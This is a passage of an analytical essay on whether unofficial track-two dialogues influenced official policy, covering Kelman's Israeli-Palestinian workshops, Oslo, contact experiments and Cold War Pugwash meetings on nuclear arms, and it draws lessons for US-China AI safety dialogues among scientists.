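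The organisers replied in *Rationale, Research, and Role Relations in the Stirling Workshop* (Alevy, Bunker and colleagues, 1974), suggesting that the two groups judged the workshop so differently partly because they had different roles and commitments. This is probably true, but it applies equally to the organisers' own favourable impressions. The charge of harm also changes what one should expect of a dialogue's organisers. The re-entry problem usually concerns a participant's loss of influence, but in Belfast in 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict, a participant could lose much more. Because the Stirling participants were grass-roots leaders, any effect on a government would have had to come through public opinion.

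### Kelman's Israelis and Palestinians

Kelman's first workshop on the Middle East, in 1971, grew out of a graduate seminar that he taught with Stephen Cohen. Kelman told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz (Tibon, 2017) that he and Cohen, who were both Jewish, doubted they could present themselves as a third party, but their students persuaded them. The participants were a small group of students in Boston. One of the Israelis, Daniel Ben-Simon, later won a seat in Israel's parliament, and one of the Palestinians went on to run Jordan's national archives. After the October 1973 war, Kelman put the work ahead of everything else and travelled throughout the Middle East organising workshops.

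By October 1993 he had brought Israelis and Arabs together about three dozen times, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Assists Mideast Peace* (1993). About two-thirds of the meetings took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and most participants came once. The participants included people who already had influence and graduate students who hoped to go into politics.

In *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, a profile published by the Harvard centre where he worked, Kelman told Nicholasen about a workshop in which the Israelis wanted the Palestinians' help with something and were getting nowhere. Then an Israeli woman acknowledged some of the wrongs that Israelis had done to Palestinians, in a way that implied partial Israeli responsibility. The atmosphere changed at once, and in the next session the two sides began to exchange ideas. Kelman said that change was usually slower and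 more cumulative. The story supports his view that acknowledgment comes before problem-solving, at least inside the room, and in this case the acknowledgment required the speaker to concede something about her own side.

In 1990, Kelman and Rouhana began a continuing workshop that discussed Israeli settlements, Palestinian refugees and Jerusalem, issues Kelman expected to become contentious a couple of years later. Official negotiations began midway through the workshop, when the Madrid conference opened on 30 October 1991. ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, describes the conference as the first time Israeli leaders negotiated face to face with Palestinians. Further talks followed in Washington.

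Some members of the group then moved into official roles. Kelman reported that four of its first Palestinian members took key places in the Palestinian negotiating teams in 1991, and that several Israeli members received posts under the government of Yitzhak Rabin, elected in 1992. These appointments are the best evidence of transfer from his workshops to the official process, but the transfer of ideas is much harder to trace. Kelman told Tibon he thought that some ideas in the official negotiations had first come up in his workshops, but he did not identify them. Demirdöğen credits the workshops with preparing people to negotiate but does not name any of those people.

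### Oslo and the letters of September 1993

Accounts of Kelman's work often conflate it with the Oslo channel, which was separate. In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began to meet PLO officials in Norway under cover of a Norwegian research institute. The academics had no mandate, though Israel's deputy foreign minister knew about the meetings. The Palestinians reported to the PLO's leaders, so one side was close to official from the start. In May the head of Israel's foreign ministry took over the Israeli side, and the channel became an official negotiation. Kelman acknowledged to Tibon that his own work, which "was always independent", never reached that level of acceptance.

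For months Rabin wanted the secret channel to merge eventually with the stalled talks in Washington. According to J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, he dropped that condition, and the two sides reached a deal in Norway without the Washington negotiators' knowledge. This matters for the claim that workshops influence negotiations through the people who attend them, because if Kelman's former participants were in the Washington delegations, the deal was reached without them.

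In letters dated 9 September 1993, the PLO and Israel recognised each other. Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, wrote that the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist in peace and security, accepted the UN Security Council resolutions on which the talks were based, and renounced terrorism. Rabin replied that, given those commitments, Israel recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people and would negotiate with it. Four days later the two men shook hands at the White House, where their representatives signed a declaration of principles for Palestinian self-government.

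Recognition did formally become an official position at Oslo, but the two leaders recognised less than people tend to remember. Nicholasen writes that Israelis and Palestinians recognised each other's national identity and legitimacy, but Rabin's letter recognised the PLO's standing to negotiate and did not mention a Palestinian state. According to openDemocracy, track two at Oslo was meant to help each side acknowledge the other's experiences, including the suffering of Palestinian refugees and the memory of the Holocaust. Neither letter acknowledged these, and the negotiators put in writing only the politically usable part of whatever understanding they reached in Norway.

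Official recognition also helped the unofficial dialogue. Three weeks after the handshake, Kelman told The Harvard Crimson that it would benefit his continuing group, which now had "a better atmosphere" for discussing refugees and Jerusalem. Anyone who found the group more productive after September 1993 might credit the group with a change the two leaders had made.

### Kelman's claim and the four tests

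Kelman claimed a modest influence for his workshops soon after the 1993 breakthrough, in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough* (Kelman, 1995). The workshops did come before the breakthrough, as his claim requires, but this may be weak evidence because they began in 1971, before almost everything in the peace process, including its failures. The PLO's demand for recognition and the idea of two states were also familiar in public debate long before 1993, so the order of events cannot show that officials got either from the workshops in Cambridge.

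The claim that Kelman's workshops shaped the content of the 1993 Oslo agreements is weak. Both the workshops and the letters exchanged by Israel and the PLO included mutual recognition, but so did most serious peace proposals. Kelman's continuing group worked on settlements, refugees and Jerusalem, and the Declaration of Principles postponed all three issues. If the group's ideas did influence official negotiations, the influence would most likely appear in the later final-status talks, which failed.

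Some workshop participants became negotiators, which gave their ideas a way into the official process, but the decisive talks took place elsewhere. Nobody has produced an official's memorandum or testimony linking a workshop to the letters. Support that looks independent can come from Kelman himself. Demirdöğen, for example, writes that the workshops laid the groundwork for Oslo, but she cites Kelman's 1995 article for this.

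The rival explanations for the Oslo agreement are very strong. The Soviet Union, which had supported the PLO, collapsed in 1991. The PLO had lost its funding from Arab governments after backing Iraq in the Gulf War. Palestinians in the occupied territories had been in revolt since 1987, and Israelis had elected a government that promised to negotiate. In *Mediation and the Transformation of the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict*, Kriesberg compares mediators ranging from American presidents with leverage to unofficial facilitators with few resources, and credits them with different contributions at different stages. Writers also tend to credit their own profession. ADST, which diplomats run, calls the official Madrid conference the catalyst for the private talks in Norway, while Kelman's Harvard centre says in its profile of him that he helped to create the conditions for Oslo.

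The workshops probably did some good, but the tests do not show that they changed either side's official position. At the age of ninety, Kelman told Tibon that he could not point to "any dramatic impact" on the conflict, and that the real importance of his work had been to create and preserve a sense of possibility.

### Recognition without a settlement

Israel and the PLO's official recognition of each other outlasted the peace process. An Israeli extremist assassinated Rabin in 1995, talks on a final settlement broke down at Camp David in July 2000, and a second Palestinian uprising began that September. Israelis and Palestinians then killed each other in larger numbers than before 1993, but neither side formally withdrew its letter recognising the other. Israel still recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people, and the PLO still recognised Israel's right to exist.

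In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, Kelman distinguishes a settlement, whose terms reflect each side's power, from a resolution, in which the two sides become partners because the agreement meets the needs of both. He thinks Israelis and Palestinians had begun to form such a partnership after Oslo, especially among their leaders. But their new attitudes developed alongside the old ones without replacing them. People could see the other side as both a partner in peace and a mortal enemy, and when circumstances worsened, the older view returned in full force. Kelman argues that only reconciliation, in which each people stops defining itself partly by denying the other, would make the new attitudes last. His conditions for it include incorporating the other side's truth into one's own account of history and accepting responsibility for wrongs.

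This account fits what happened, but it is hard to disprove, because Kelman can attribute any agreement's success to a deep enough change in attitudes and any failure to the lack of one. It also understates the importance of politics. The negotiators had postponed decisions on borders, refugees, Jerusalem and settlements, and in the meantime Israel kept building settlements and Palestinian militants kept attacking Israelis. Hamas had rejected any recognition of Israel from the beginning, as the Center for Israel Education notes. People on both sides could reasonably conclude, without examining their own identities, that the other side's recognition was worth little.

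On both explanations, recognition allowed Israel and the PLO to negotiate directly but settled none of the questions they had to negotiate. A joint declaration by China and the United States that loss of control of AI endangers both would be valuable in the same limited way. It would leave open who must slow down, who checks that they do, and what each side gets in return. If those questions stayed open for years, each government might come to doubt that the other was sincere.

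### Who writes the histories

Nearly everything known about these meetings comes from people who helped to run them. Emery sat on Burton's panel, Mitchell was a colleague, Doob and Foltz evaluated their own workshops, and Kelman and Rouhana wrote about theirs. Even *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton's review of track two after Oslo's collapse, reports how practitioners assessed their own efforts. Insiders know what happened, and some are candid, especially Emery. But Rouhana warns that they have cognitive and motivational reasons to overestimate their impact. Few of them state specific goals, which also makes it difficult to judge whether a workshop failed.

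Most accounts leave out workshops that were planned but never held, which further distorts the record. Mitchell is unusual in describing some of them. Burton's centre spent much of 1967 preparing a workshop on the Horn of Africa, until the Six-Day War disrupted the plans. The same war ended Burton's plan for a workshop with Egyptians and Israelis, for which he had travelled repeatedly to Cairo and Tel Aviv. He then tried to bring Israelis and Palestinians together, but an influential Palestinian told the organisers that the British would not have talked to the Nazis in the middle of the Second World War. A workshop on Rhodesia did not go ahead because the British government regarded the conflict as a matter for officials, and the war of 1971 stopped one on Kashmir at the last moment.

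In total, five projects held no workshop, compared with the two that made Burton's reputation. The difference probably lies less in the method than in the parties' willingness to come. Emery took the willingness of Indonesians, Malaysians and Singaporeans to meet as evidence that they already leaned towards cooperation. Governments that let their people attend are therefore more likely than others to soften their positions soon afterwards, whatever happens at the meeting, so a collection of successful cases will overstate the meetings' effect. Secrecy can also hide real successes, and Burton's panel prepared a cover story in case anyone found out about the London talks.

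## Comparative studies and experiments on whether workshop effects last and spread

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on organisers' accounts of single meetings by comparing multiple meetings. Others have run experiments that randomly assign who talks to the other side and in what role. The comparisons trace how ideas move towards governments, but they cover few cases and have no control group. The experiments have control groups, but they measure how ordinary people feel about each other, not what governments say.

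### What went with transfer

The widest comparison covers 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives from 1992 to 2004. Çuhadar and Dayton sorted them by who took part and by whether the organisers wanted to produce ideas that official negotiators could adopt or to improve relations between the participants. Academics, policymakers and other professionals worked on ideas for negotiators in 38 initiatives, while ordinary people, often young, worked on relations in 27. Only one grass-roots initiative aimed to produce ideas for negotiators. They then interviewed 19 organisers and held discussions with two further groups of ten.

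The number of projects aimed at negotiators rose and fell with the official talks. Çuhadar and Dayton counted 28 between the Oslo agreement and the uprising of 2000, and nine in the shorter period that followed, while the number of projects on relations stayed at 14. This makes it hard to infer influence from timing. If organisers start more dialogues when governments are already talking, dialogue and diplomatic progress will appear together whether or not either helps the other. Çuhadar and Dayton also cite work by Ronald Fisher and Susan Allen Nan suggesting that unofficial dialogue is most useful before official negotiations begin. That may be right, but the same doubt about timing applies.

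Most organisers put little effort into getting ideas from the meeting to the negotiators. Their favourite method was to invite influential people, but most had only a vague idea of how those people would change anything afterwards, and few showed much interest in how officials reach decisions. They also disagreed about whom to invite. One organiser wanted only elites, another technical experts with political connections, and a third thought journalists mattered most, but nobody had tested any of these beliefs.

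Two more direct methods, contacting the official negotiators or mediators and getting participants into the delegations, seemed to work better. One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit, and the mediators tried some of its ideas in the negotiations. The summit failed, but the ideas can be traced from the organisation to the negotiations, which the accounts of Kelman's workshops do not make possible.

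Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy*, looked more closely at four initiatives on water and on Jerusalem and found much the same pattern on both subjects. Organisers relied mainly on influential participants, and they had more effect on the process of negotiation than on its outcome. Water is a more technical subject than the status of Jerusalem, which touches religion and national identity. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that a technical subject is enough by itself for ideas to pass from experts to officials.

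Çuhadar observed successful transfer to an outcome only once. In that case, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategies well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political willingness. With only one success, it is impossible to tell which of these conditions mattered most or whether all of them were necessary. The need for political willingness fits Rouhana's view that a government must have its own reasons to change. Çuhadar also found that the uneven movement of people and ideas into the official talks was a clear barrier. If former participants advise only one of two delegations, the other may well treat a jointly developed idea as its opponent's proposal.

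A later water project reached an official decision. According to the Arava Institute, an environmental institute in Israel, its unofficial forum spent four years mediating between the Palestinian Water Authority and the Israeli Civil Administration, which had disagreed for years over the route of a pipeline through the West Bank. In July 2022 the Israeli side issued a permit for 30 kilometres of pipe to carry water to farmers in the Jordan Valley. This is the institute's account of its own success, but outsiders can check whether the permit exists. However, both parties were official bodies from the start, so no private person had to persuade a ministry. The case shows that an unofficial go-between can help two agencies settle a technical matter within their powers, which is much easier than changing a state's policy.

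Fisher's *Paving the Way* (2005) compares nine long, violent conflicts in which third parties held workshops. One chapter covers semi-official meetings in England between Afrikaners and the African National Congress from 1987 to 1990, and another covers unofficial diplomacy between Georgians and South Ossetians. Fisher focused on how the workshops' results spread beyond the participants. According to Çuhadar and Dayton, he concluded that such efforts often helped the wider search for peace. Since all nine conflicts had workshops, the comparison can't show how similar conflicts would have gone without them.

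Later research has widened the question more than it has settled it. *Transfer 2.0* (Çuhadar and Paffenholz, 2020) argues that scholars can use the same methods to study other ways of including outsiders in peace talks. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023) examines the wars in Yemen and Syria, describes both effective transfers and obstacles, and includes an appendix on the difficulty of tracking transfer. Much of the evidence still comes from people inside the meetings, although the officials they were meant to influence would be better sources. *Tracking for peace* (De Vries and Maoz) notes that researchers have rarely examined the effectiveness of these meetings, and it draws on the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants. A Princeton University group interviewed 80 organisers and participants in several countries.

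### Experiments on the people who attend

Psychologists have studied what happens in the meetings themselves far more rigorously. Much of their work starts from the contact hypothesis, which Gordon Allport made famous. It holds that members of hostile groups think better of each other after meeting, especially if they meet as equals, share a goal and have the approval of some authority. *The power of being heard* (Bruneau and Saxe, 2012) cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled the results of many studies and found general support for this. But the same two researchers had reported in 2005 that contact improved the attitudes of the dominant group and generally did little for those of the other group.

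Few of these studies follow people for long. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) is an exception. It compared participants in a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, where the ethnic conflict was still unresolved, with two control groups. A year later, the participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group and gave more money to help its poor children. The donations matter because expressing empathy on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. This is the best evidence available here that a few days together can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show whether any participant influenced a political decision.

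Bruneau and Saxe tested whether the same experience benefits both sides. Their first study took place in Phoenix, Arizona, six months after the state passed a harsh immigration law, with 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants. Each participant spent 20 to 30 minutes in a text chat with someone from the other group, whom they could see on video but not hear. One person, chosen at random, wrote about the difficulties facing their own group, and the other summarised the account in their own words, without comment. Before and after the chat, participants answered nine questions about the other group, mixed in with fifty others to hide the purpose.

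The second study repeated this with 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv and 65 Palestinians in Ramallah. It added a control condition, in which people read an essay by someone from the other side and wrote one of their own, but nobody replied. The table gives the average change in attitude towards the other group on a 100-point scale.

| Participants | Described their own group's difficulties | Summarised the other person's account | Read and wrote without a partner |
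|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | no such condition |
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 | −4.2 | no such condition |
| Israelis | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 | about 0 |

The stronger groups gained most from listening, and the weaker groups from being listened to. Mexican immigrants who had to summarise a white American's troubles ended up with a worse opinion of white Americans. Palestinians in the control condition, who wrote without a partner, wrote at least as much as those who had one, but their attitudes did not change. Among those with a partner, attitudes improved more when they thought the Israeli had summarised them well, while finding the Israeli likeable made no difference. That fits Kelman's practice of having each side repeat the other's concerns until the other side accepts the summary. The results also suggest that the exercise affects the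 two sides differently, although everyone in his workshops both summarised and was summarised.

The results have limits, some of which Bruneau and Saxe point out. The figures for Israelis do not differ reliably between conditions, and the gain of 1.5 among Mexican immigrants is too small to distinguish from no change. The partners were trained assistants whose scripts included conciliatory lines, such as a remark that not all Israelis were like this, and they were more tactful than real adversaries usually are. Three Palestinians withdrew on learning they would have to talk to an Israeli. Bruneau and Saxe never measured how powerful participants felt, so their explanation in terms of power is a hypothesis. Most importantly, when they questioned the Israelis and Palestinians again a week later, no significant effect remained.

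Hearing from the other side can also do harm. Bruneau and Saxe describe an experiment in which white Canadians watched a documentary about the hardships of a Native Canadian woman. Among those who expected to be blamed, taking her perspective worsened attitudes towards Native Canadians. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a radio soap opera about conciliation between ethnic groups had good effects, but these disappeared among people who also heard the other sides' views on a talk show. Organisers of dialogues cannot assume that more frankness will bring more goodwill.

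### How willing participants inflate an effect

Comparisons between people who attended a dialogue and people who stayed away are subject to selection bias, because the two groups may have differed before the dialogue began. The resulting error can be large.

Suppose that organisers could invite any of 100 experts in a country, and that a questionnaire scores each expert's trust in the other side from 0 to 100. Twenty-four are sympathetic and score 70, and the other 76 are wary and score 40. Twenty accept the invitation and, as one would expect, most of these are sympathetic (16 sympathetic and four wary). Their average score before the meeting is 64. The 80 who stay away, eight sympathetic and 72 wary, average 43.

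Suppose the meeting raises each participant's score by three points and changes nobody else's. A researcher who compares the groups afterwards finds an average of 67 among those who attended and 43 among those who did not. The gap is 24 points, but 21 of them existed before the meeting. If the researcher attributed the whole gap to the meeting, they would overstate its effect eightfold.

Questioning participants both before and after the meeting solves this problem, but the comparison can mislead if some of them skip the second questionnaire. If the four wary participants don't reply, the researcher will compare the original average of 64 with an average of 73 among the 16 who do, and see a gain of nine points, three times the real one. This is a practical concern, since Doob and Foltz's follow-up of the Stirling workshop also missed some participants.

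The best remedy for self-selection is to recruit more volunteers than there are places and choose participants by lot. The two groups are then equally willing to attend, apart from chance differences, and researchers should keep trying to reach everyone in both. Random assignment protects the comparisons in Bruneau and Saxe's experiments, but it does not make their volunteers typical of Israelis or Palestinians, because people who would never sign up are not in the draw. In Sri Lanka, the value of Malhotra and Liyanage's comparison depends on how similar the control groups and participants were in their willingness to meet the other side.

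Inviting sympathisers may also reduce a workshop's real effect. Nearly half of the organisers in Çuhadar and Dayton's study worried about attracting the "usual suspects", who already favoured peacebuilding. In Bruneau and Saxe's second study, the opinions of participants who began with the worst view of the other side tended to improve most. Some of that difference is probably an illusion, since hostile participants had more room to improve, and people who give unusually harsh answers one day often give milder ones the next anyway. Even so, a dialogue full of sympathisers is likely to get good survey results afterwards while changing few minds.

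### Why the experiments and the comparisons do not join up

Rouhana separates two steps that practitioners tend to merge. A workshop has to change its participants, and those participants then have to affect the conflict. The experiments test whether workshops change participants. The comparisons of initiatives examine whether participants affect politics, usually without having measured whether the participants changed. No study here follows the same people through both steps with a control group.

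The experiments rely on people who are available, such as the young adults, averaging 24 years of age, whom Bruneau and Saxe recruited in Tel Aviv and Ramallah. Government advisers are harder to study because only a handful work on any subject, and few would agree to be randomly assigned to attend a meeting or not. They may also refuse questionnaires, particularly when the meeting is confidential. Researchers also cannot observe what the same government would have decided if the workshop had never happened.

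The two groups of researchers also study different kinds of change. An Israeli negotiator can use a Palestinian proposal about holy sites without liking Palestinians any better, while a teacher can come home sympathetic to the other side but know nobody in the government. Çuhadar's finding that initiatives affected the process of negotiation rests on what people learned and later used, which an average warmth score would not measure. If what spreads from workshops is mostly learning, then a week-long change in feeling may matter less than the experiments seem to imply, and so may its disappearance.

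The organisers tend to explain the conflict in psychological terms. In Çuhadar and Dayton's study, 35 of 39 named prejudice, distrust, fear or similar factors as central to it. Eight, mostly Palestinians, mentioned the imbalance of power or the experience of occupation. Some who thought the occupation was the main cause still ran projects on prejudice, and Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that funding and their organisations' missions were among the reasons. Many who worked on relationships at the grass roots could not explain how a change in the participants would reach the rest of society, and the experiments do not explain this either.

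### What carries over to scientists

The lessons about access to officials seem reasonable to extend to IDAIS, because they concern how governments take in outside ideas and don't depend on the participants being ethnic enemies. Çuhadar and Dayton would call a published statement an artifact, which organisers send to decision-makers, and by their account direct contact with negotiators gives better access. The scientists' presentations to officials in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai therefore deserve more attention than the number of signatures, as does whether signatories later advise a delegation. Çuhadar's barrier also applies, since a joint proposal could lose its joint character if the Chinese government listened to its signatories and Western governments did not listen to theirs.

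Selection bias is at least as much of a problem in the AI safety dialogues. Researchers who fear loss of control of AI have more reason to travel to a meeting about it than researchers who think the danger is imaginary. Agreement among attendees is evidence that concern exists in both countries, which an official may not have known, but it is weak evidence that the meeting produced the concern or that most AI researchers in either country share it. Counting signatures can't settle either point, but a survey of the signatories' views before their first meeting would help show whether the meetings changed them.

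That AI safety is a technical subject offers limited reassurance, because dialogues on water, which is also technical, did not clearly do better than those on Jerusalem in Çuhadar's study. The pipeline agreement involved agencies that could issue a permit and a route that they could draw on a map. Screening orders for synthetic DNA seems closer to that case than limiting how fast laboratories may build more capable systems, because a regulator could adopt screening without first settling which country leads.

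The measured attitude changes are a poor guide to the size or duration of any changes among scientists in AI safety dialogues. A score that rises eight points after a short chat and returns to its starting level a week later is weak evidence about scientists who have read each other's work for years and meet repeatedly for several days. The Sri Lankan workshop is closer in length, but its participants had to overcome an ethnic war.

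It is unclear how the finding about being heard applies to these dialogues. Bruneau and Saxe found that the weaker side gained most when the other side listened and repeated its concerns accurately, but the weaker groups they studied were undocumented immigrants and people living under occupation. China is a great power, and a Turing Award winner from Tsinghua is not in a comparable position. An organiser could still use the exercise with little effort by asking each delegation to summarise the other's complaint about export controls or distillation before anyone drafts a text. The Canadian experiment gives a reason for caution, because a scientist who expects to be blamed for his country's policy may leave with a lower opinion of his critics.

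## The record of scientists' dialogues on nuclear weapons

In a statement signed in Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" (quoted in Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, 2024). They wanted a similar effort for AI. The comparison is attractive because scientists from two hostile powers met privately to discuss weapons that their governments were racing to build. Some of them concluded that one of these weapons made both countries less safe, and a few years later the governments signed a treaty limiting it.

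Nobody knows why a nuclear catastrophe did not happen, so the claim that scientists' dialogues helped prevent one is hard to defend as history. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, the main book on the subject, lists American restraint, Soviet fear, wise leaders, deterrence and luck as possible reasons. Others draw the opposite lesson from the nuclear age. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (July 2026) states that humanity once had a chance to avoid living under the threat of nuclear weapons, and that "we failed". Historians can say more about whether the scientists' meetings changed what the American or Soviet government was willing to sign.

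### Pugwash and the Doty group

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in July 1957, when twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Two years earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein had issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other opportunity to discuss security with each other, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that tests the claims made for Pugwash one by one.

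The Pugwash conferences were better at starting conversations than at working through technical problems. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) argues that the scientists needed smaller and more effective forums to influence policy. Participants at the 1960 conference in Moscow proposed one, which became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, often called the Doty group after Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the American side. The Ford Foundation paid for it, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured Soviet cooperation. The group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964 and last met in Moscow in August 1975, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide, *RG XXI-B*.

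Members of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS) had better access to government than most unofficial dialogues do. At its Moscow meeting in December 1967, the Americans included Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The Soviet participants included Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general who was deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the arms industry. Observers sat at the back and took no part. They included a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*. In practice this was a track 1.5 meeting, at least on the Soviet side.

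### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scientists had taken part in the debate for years, mostly at their governments' invitation. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc governments sent experts to Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect a secret test. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes of the December 1967 meeting, records that Franklin Long, an American chemist in the Doty group, cited the experts who had done the background analysis for a test ban as a model for talks on missiles.

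The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which seismographs could confuse with earthquakes. Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and Moscow thought the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff and which the host country could not secretly alter. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few automatic stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. His offer included the kind of station the scientists had proposed three months earlier, which is some evidence that the dialogue influenced the Soviet position.

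But the treaty did not include the black boxes. Kennedy's government held out for more inspections, and Khrushchev felt cheated because he believed Americans had indicated that three would be enough. That belief came partly from a conversation between Wiesner and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov, so an informal exchange seems to have helped give Khrushchev a false idea of Kennedy's position. The governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban, an option that President Eisenhower had offered Khrushchev in 1959.

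The treaty also has strong rival explanations. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the treaty as "hastily arranged" after the crisis, though it also credits conversations at Pugwash with supporting arms control throughout the Cold War. Some insiders were less impressed, including Aleksandr Vinogradov, a Soviet geochemist, who complained in December 1967 that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal. The complete test ban was one of his two examples.

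### The Soviet turn on missile defence

The second case, which scholars usually cite, concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. By the early 1960s some American scientists thought these weapons were dangerous, even though they were meant only to protect people. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and that a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. The victim could still fire 200 in return, which should be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker had a defence that could stop 200 missiles, it would do little against a full attack of 1,000, but it would stop everything the victim had left. Each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and in the meantime each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence.

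The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the Soviet government was already building a missile defence around Moscow in 1964, when it paraded a large interceptor through the city. Jack Ruina, an American engineer, argued that year for banning such defences, but his Soviet colleagues opposed the idea. Millionshchikov recalled in December 1967 that they had not even thought it necessary to analyse the proposal. Their memories of destruction in the Second World War were too vivid for them to put it to the public.

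Some Soviet scientists changed their minds. According to most of the evidence Rani reviews, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument for limiting missile defence in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. Rani thinks reading could not easily have had the same effect on a Soviet scientist, because American articles discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also benefit the Soviet Union, and they could return to the subject when the first attempt failed. She finds no evidence that the idea came out of the meetings, since the Americans brought it with them.

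The minutes of December 1967 are more mixed. Shchukin repeated at length the Soviet view that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. He, Millionshchikov and the historian Vladimir Khvostov thought it was the Americans who had changed their position, since they now agreed to discuss offensive and defensive missiles together. Wiesner partly accepted this, saying that in early 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of ABMs. Yet the agenda the Soviets proposed included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". When Doty asked how, the physicist Lev Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick defences, and Shchukin said that a system too weak to affect the balance would be a "cobweb". Generals were listening, so these scientists may not have said everything they believed.

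Officials were making the same argument through their own channels. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the American arms control agency, told the Soviet ambassador over lunch that both countries could give up building major ABM systems (Nazarkin, 2021, *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, citing the ambassador's memoirs). That month, the head of the Soviet delegation at Pugwash was still resisting the idea. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. The scientists were therefore not the only source of the idea. They may still have been more persuasive, since a Soviet leader had good reason to distrust an American defence secretary who advised him not to defend his cities.

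Before the December meeting, officials briefed the American scientists, and most of the US government's Soviet specialists thought the most useful result would be to bring Moscow to official talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). The National Security Council (1967) was unsure why the Soviets had agreed to meet. A note from its files calls the invitation "a sign of interest" but adds that it could be a "fishing expedition" before official talks. Six months after the meeting, with the Vietnam War still under way, the Soviet government agreed to negotiate on both kinds of missile. Its scientists had given little warning of this. They had devoted much of the December meeting to the war, and Millionshchikov had said he could not imagine an arms agreement while it risked a military confrontation.

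The scientists' influence on the leadership is plausible but poorly documented. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest argument for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces*, though the book's publisher concedes that many observers consider such activists' influence negligible. Soviet Pugwash scientists had connections to the top leaders, who took notice in 1967 when two members of the delegation disagreed publicly over whether to limit ABMs. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist appealed to the leaders directly. Evangelista told an interviewer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to the notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. As with Kelman's workshops, people are easier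 to trace than ideas. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation when official talks opened in 1969, and by then Kissinger was directing American policy from the White House.

Other things had also changed. Khrushchev, who had boasted that Soviet missiles could hit a fly in space, lost power in October 1964, and his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. The Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles, so it could negotiate as an equal. Its own missile defences were disappointing and expensive, and the United States had announced in 1967 that it would build some too. Soviet military doctrine was also moving from striking first in a crisis to making sure it could retaliate, and much of the pressure for that change came from the military. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* explains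 that Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet offensive threat.

Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. In one, technical advisers had already convinced the Soviet leaders that missile defence would not work, so the leaders gave up little by limiting it and would have done so without the scientists. In the other, some leaders still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. This puts the chance that the scientists were decisive at about a half at most, yet she calls Pugwash a proof that track two can have very large effects. A commenter on her study objected that this claim does not fit her odds, since she also writes that the leaders were already strongly disposed to accept limits. The objection seems right, although the conference would still have been worth its cost if it made a good treaty somewhat more likely.

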